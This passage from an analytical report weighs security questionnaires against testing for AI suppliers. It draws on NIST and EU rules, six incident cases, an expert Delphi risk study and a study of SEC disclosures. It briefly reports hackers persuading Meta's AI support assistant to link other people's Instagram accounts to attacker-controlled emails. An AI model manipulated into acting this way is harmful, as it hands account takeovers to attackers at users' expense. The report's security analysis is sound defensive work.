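Under Article 15, a provider may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but can also meet the requirement in other ways. Article 14 sets a stricter requirement for human control. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it and halt it in a safe state.

In NIST's draft, ID.IM-04 covers incident response plans. For AI systems, Megas and colleagues recommend procedures to reduce what the model can reach, find the problem in the logs and restore a stable version of the model, perhaps with an earlier version of its data. They give this priority 3. These procedures would help technical staff repair a hospital's AI assistant, but a doctor who needs an answer in the meantime depends on the hospital's own fallback, which ID.IM-04 does not describe.

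The FDA's guidance includes resilience and recovery among its controls. The 2025 industrial guidance is closer to what a hospital ward or plant needs, because it tells operators to decide in advance when to return a process to ordinary automation or manual control.

A dated record of a planned drill in which staff switched off the assistant during an ordinary shift is better evidence than a written plan alone. The record should show how long the first manual answer took, how many questions staff could handle in an hour, and how long they could have continued. The months of disruption at Synnovis suggest that an hour-long drill leaves much untested.

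The hospital should also test whether staff catch a wrong answer, since a drill that only switches the assistant off would not test that. In a training copy of the assistant, a pharmacist could put a false maximum dose in a guideline and see whether anybody notices before the simulated patient gets the drug.

### Six cases, asked in advance

The table applies the five questions to cases described above. "Yes" means that a correct answer would have revealed the weakness before the attack. "Not tested" means that the public accounts do not show how the service would have coped with a failure. These judgements rely on hindsight, and a real assessor would have had to spot the same facts among hundreds of other answers.

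| Case | Credentials | Outside interfaces | Cloud changes | Suppliers | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Partly: the key had no cap, but it was on a personal machine | Only while the login was broken | Not involved | Not involved | Yes, if asked about the login check |
| Sysdig's cloud case | Yes: test keys still worked | Yes: the buckets were public | Yes: an ordinary user could edit an administrator's function | Not involved | Not tested |
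| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, at LiteLLM: a scanner could read the publishing token | No: the code came in an ordinary update | Not involved | Partly: customers would find LiteLLM but not Trivy | Not tested |
| Claude Mythos, as reported | Yes, if listed by person and model | No: the login was genuine | Unknown | Partly: the vendor, but not the leak at Mercor | Not tested |
| Xsolis | Unknown | No: phishing deceived somebody | Unknown | Partly: what hospitals could lose, but not how | Not tested |
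| DJI Romo | No: owners were entitled to their tokens | Yes, if tested with two owners' tokens | Not involved | Partly: DJI's access, but not strangers' | Not tested |

The unnamed victim that Sysdig described had the most to gain from an assessment, because its weaknesses were ordinary and had probably existed for some time. Until the login broke, the METR researcher could have truthfully said that only people who signed in through Google could use the machine. None of the questions would have revealed who at Xsolis would fall for a phishing message, but a customer could have asked how many records one deceived employee could reach.

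The cases also expose some gaps in the questions themselves.

NIST's ID.AM-01 reads "Inventories of hardware managed by the organization are maintained". METR's key was on a computer that a researcher had rented personally, so a complete inventory of METR's hardware would have omitted that computer. Starting from the keys instead of the hardware avoids this problem. If the model provider records the network addresses that use each key, the key's owner can look for any that do not belong to a known machine.

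**Suppliers' suppliers.** For GV.SC-06, Megas and colleagues advise customers to ensure that suppliers perform "their own due diligence". Each company then has to rely on the next one's answer. A hospital whose assistant contained LiteLLM would have been three steps from Trivy: hospital to vendor, vendor to LiteLLM, LiteLLM to its scanner. If each company had an 80% chance of passing on a complete answer (an invented figure), the hospital would have learned about Trivy with probability

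$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51.$$

A contract can shorten the chain by requiring the vendor to name its build tools and the credentials they can read.

Under GV.SC-04, an organisation ranks suppliers by their importance to itself, so ten hospitals could each follow it fully without learning that they all depend on the same company. The FDA's guidance comes closest of these texts to addressing harm across several customers. It calls for device makers to provide a "multi-patient harm view", an account of how an attack could harm many patients and how the system would respond, but each maker covers only its own products. To find shared suppliers, somebody would have to compare the hospitals' lists. Europe's financial regulators already do this for banks under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, using the banks' registers of technology suppliers to identify the critical ones.

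### How 272 experts rated the risk

Frameworks list what an organisation should manage, but they don't measure how serious the danger is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study. Participants in a Delphi study give ratings and reasons anonymously, see the others' responses, and can then revise their ratings. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

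One of the 24 risks was "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which covers flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or unsafe behaviour. This risk is close to the subject of the cases above. Of the experts, 103 claimed knowledge of it. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

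AI system security was not among the five risks rated most severe. The fifth, false information, averaged 3.44 out of 5, so AI system security averaged no more than that. The experts estimated that if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, each of the 24 risks would still have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance stayed above 10% for only five risks, which did not include AI system security, so the estimate for it was roughly between 5% and 10%.

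The experts rated a separate category, weapons and cyberattacks, higher. Its average rating was 3.49, with a 21% chance of catastrophe if current practices continued. That category covers people using AI to attack others, as in the attempt on the Monterrey water utility. It does not cover break-ins to AI systems, so the 21% does not measure the danger from stolen keys or careless vendors.

Saeri and colleagues describe finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. For health care, they single out loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. The study groups utilities with shops, transport and warehouses, so it has no separate rating for water plants. For almost all the risks, the study's experts considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible.

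The probabilities are the experts' opinions rather than observed frequencies. Experts in a field tend to give higher chances of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and these experts rated only risks in their own areas. Some had also volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. None of the six cases comes near a million deaths or $100 billion.

The scale also ranks some harms oddly. Any privacy breach affecting more than a million people is severe (level 4), which would include the Xsolis breach, while 1 to 99 deaths are only level 3. METR's $600,000 would be minor (level 2). An average across such different harms is a rough guide to what worries experts, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to spend money on protecting records or on keeping doses correct. The study also did not cover which protective measures work.

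### What companies disclosed before 1,901 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies judge these risks by comparing what they wrote in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, with what later happened. These companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misstatements.

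The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the 24 types of risk used in the Delphi study, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not name that type of risk before the event or in its next report.

In their disclosures, companies missed between 30% and 42% of incidents in the best-disclosed group of risks, which included security vulnerabilities. For a wider category of system failures, which includes security flaws, false information and unreliable systems, the share missed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. Companies missed 98% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation.

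A company can easily appear to have disclosed a type of risk, because one general sentence can count as a match for many incidents. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 54% of system failures still appeared to have been disclosed in advance, compared with 62% before shuffling. Much of the apparent foresight therefore came from companies that listed many risks.

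One of the incidents was a compromise of an AI system, in which hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant in April 2026 to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. Meta had warned in its January filing that its AI work "may introduce" new vulnerabilities. In its 30 April filing, it changed this to "have introduced" but did not mention the takeovers. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

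A missing disclosure does not prove that a company ignored the risk, since the event may have been too small to matter to its investors. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents. The study also leaves out 6,771 incidents that involved no company that files with the SEC. Anthropic, a private company, is excluded, so the comparison would not include the Mythos case.

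### Paperwork and tests

Critics often say that questionnaires measure how well a company completes paperwork. DJI's Romo, for example, had three security certifications despite its flaw. Allmendinger and colleagues cite studies in which companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks in SEC filings were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Suppliers may likewise learn which answers customers expect on a standard questionnaire.

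Timing is another weakness. Suppose a flaw starts at a random moment and lasts $d$ days, and somebody checks every $T$ days, where $T$ is longer than $d$. The chance that a check falls while the flaw exists is

$$\frac{d}{T}.$$

If METR's login was broken for four days (METR says only "several"), a yearly check would have had about a 1% chance of catching it and a weekly check a 57% chance. A daily check would certainly have fallen within the four days. A program can test a login page every few minutes, far more often than anyone could send a supplier a long questionnaire.

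Defenders of questionnaires reply that answering one creates an obligation. If a supplier states in a contract that it revokes stolen keys within an hour, the customer can hold it to that, and somebody at the supplier has to make it possible. Evidence from outside AI suggests that compulsory records can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The SEC has also settled charges against companies, including Facebook and the publisher Pearson, for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. These examples involve public filings backed by a regulator, which have much more force than a private questionnaire that nobody reads again.

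The mines had to publish their actual safety records, not just confirm that they had a safety policy. The same distinction applies to AI suppliers. Almost any supplier is likely to answer yes to "Do you manage credentials?", but if the assessment requests the current list of keys, a tester can compare it with the provider's own records.

Testing can also miss things, because testers usually examine only what they know about, and METR's testers might not have known about the researcher's machine. Each method can correct the other. If a vendor lists 12 keys for a hospital's assistant and the model provider's records show 14 in use, the hospital should find out who holds the other two before it renews the contract.
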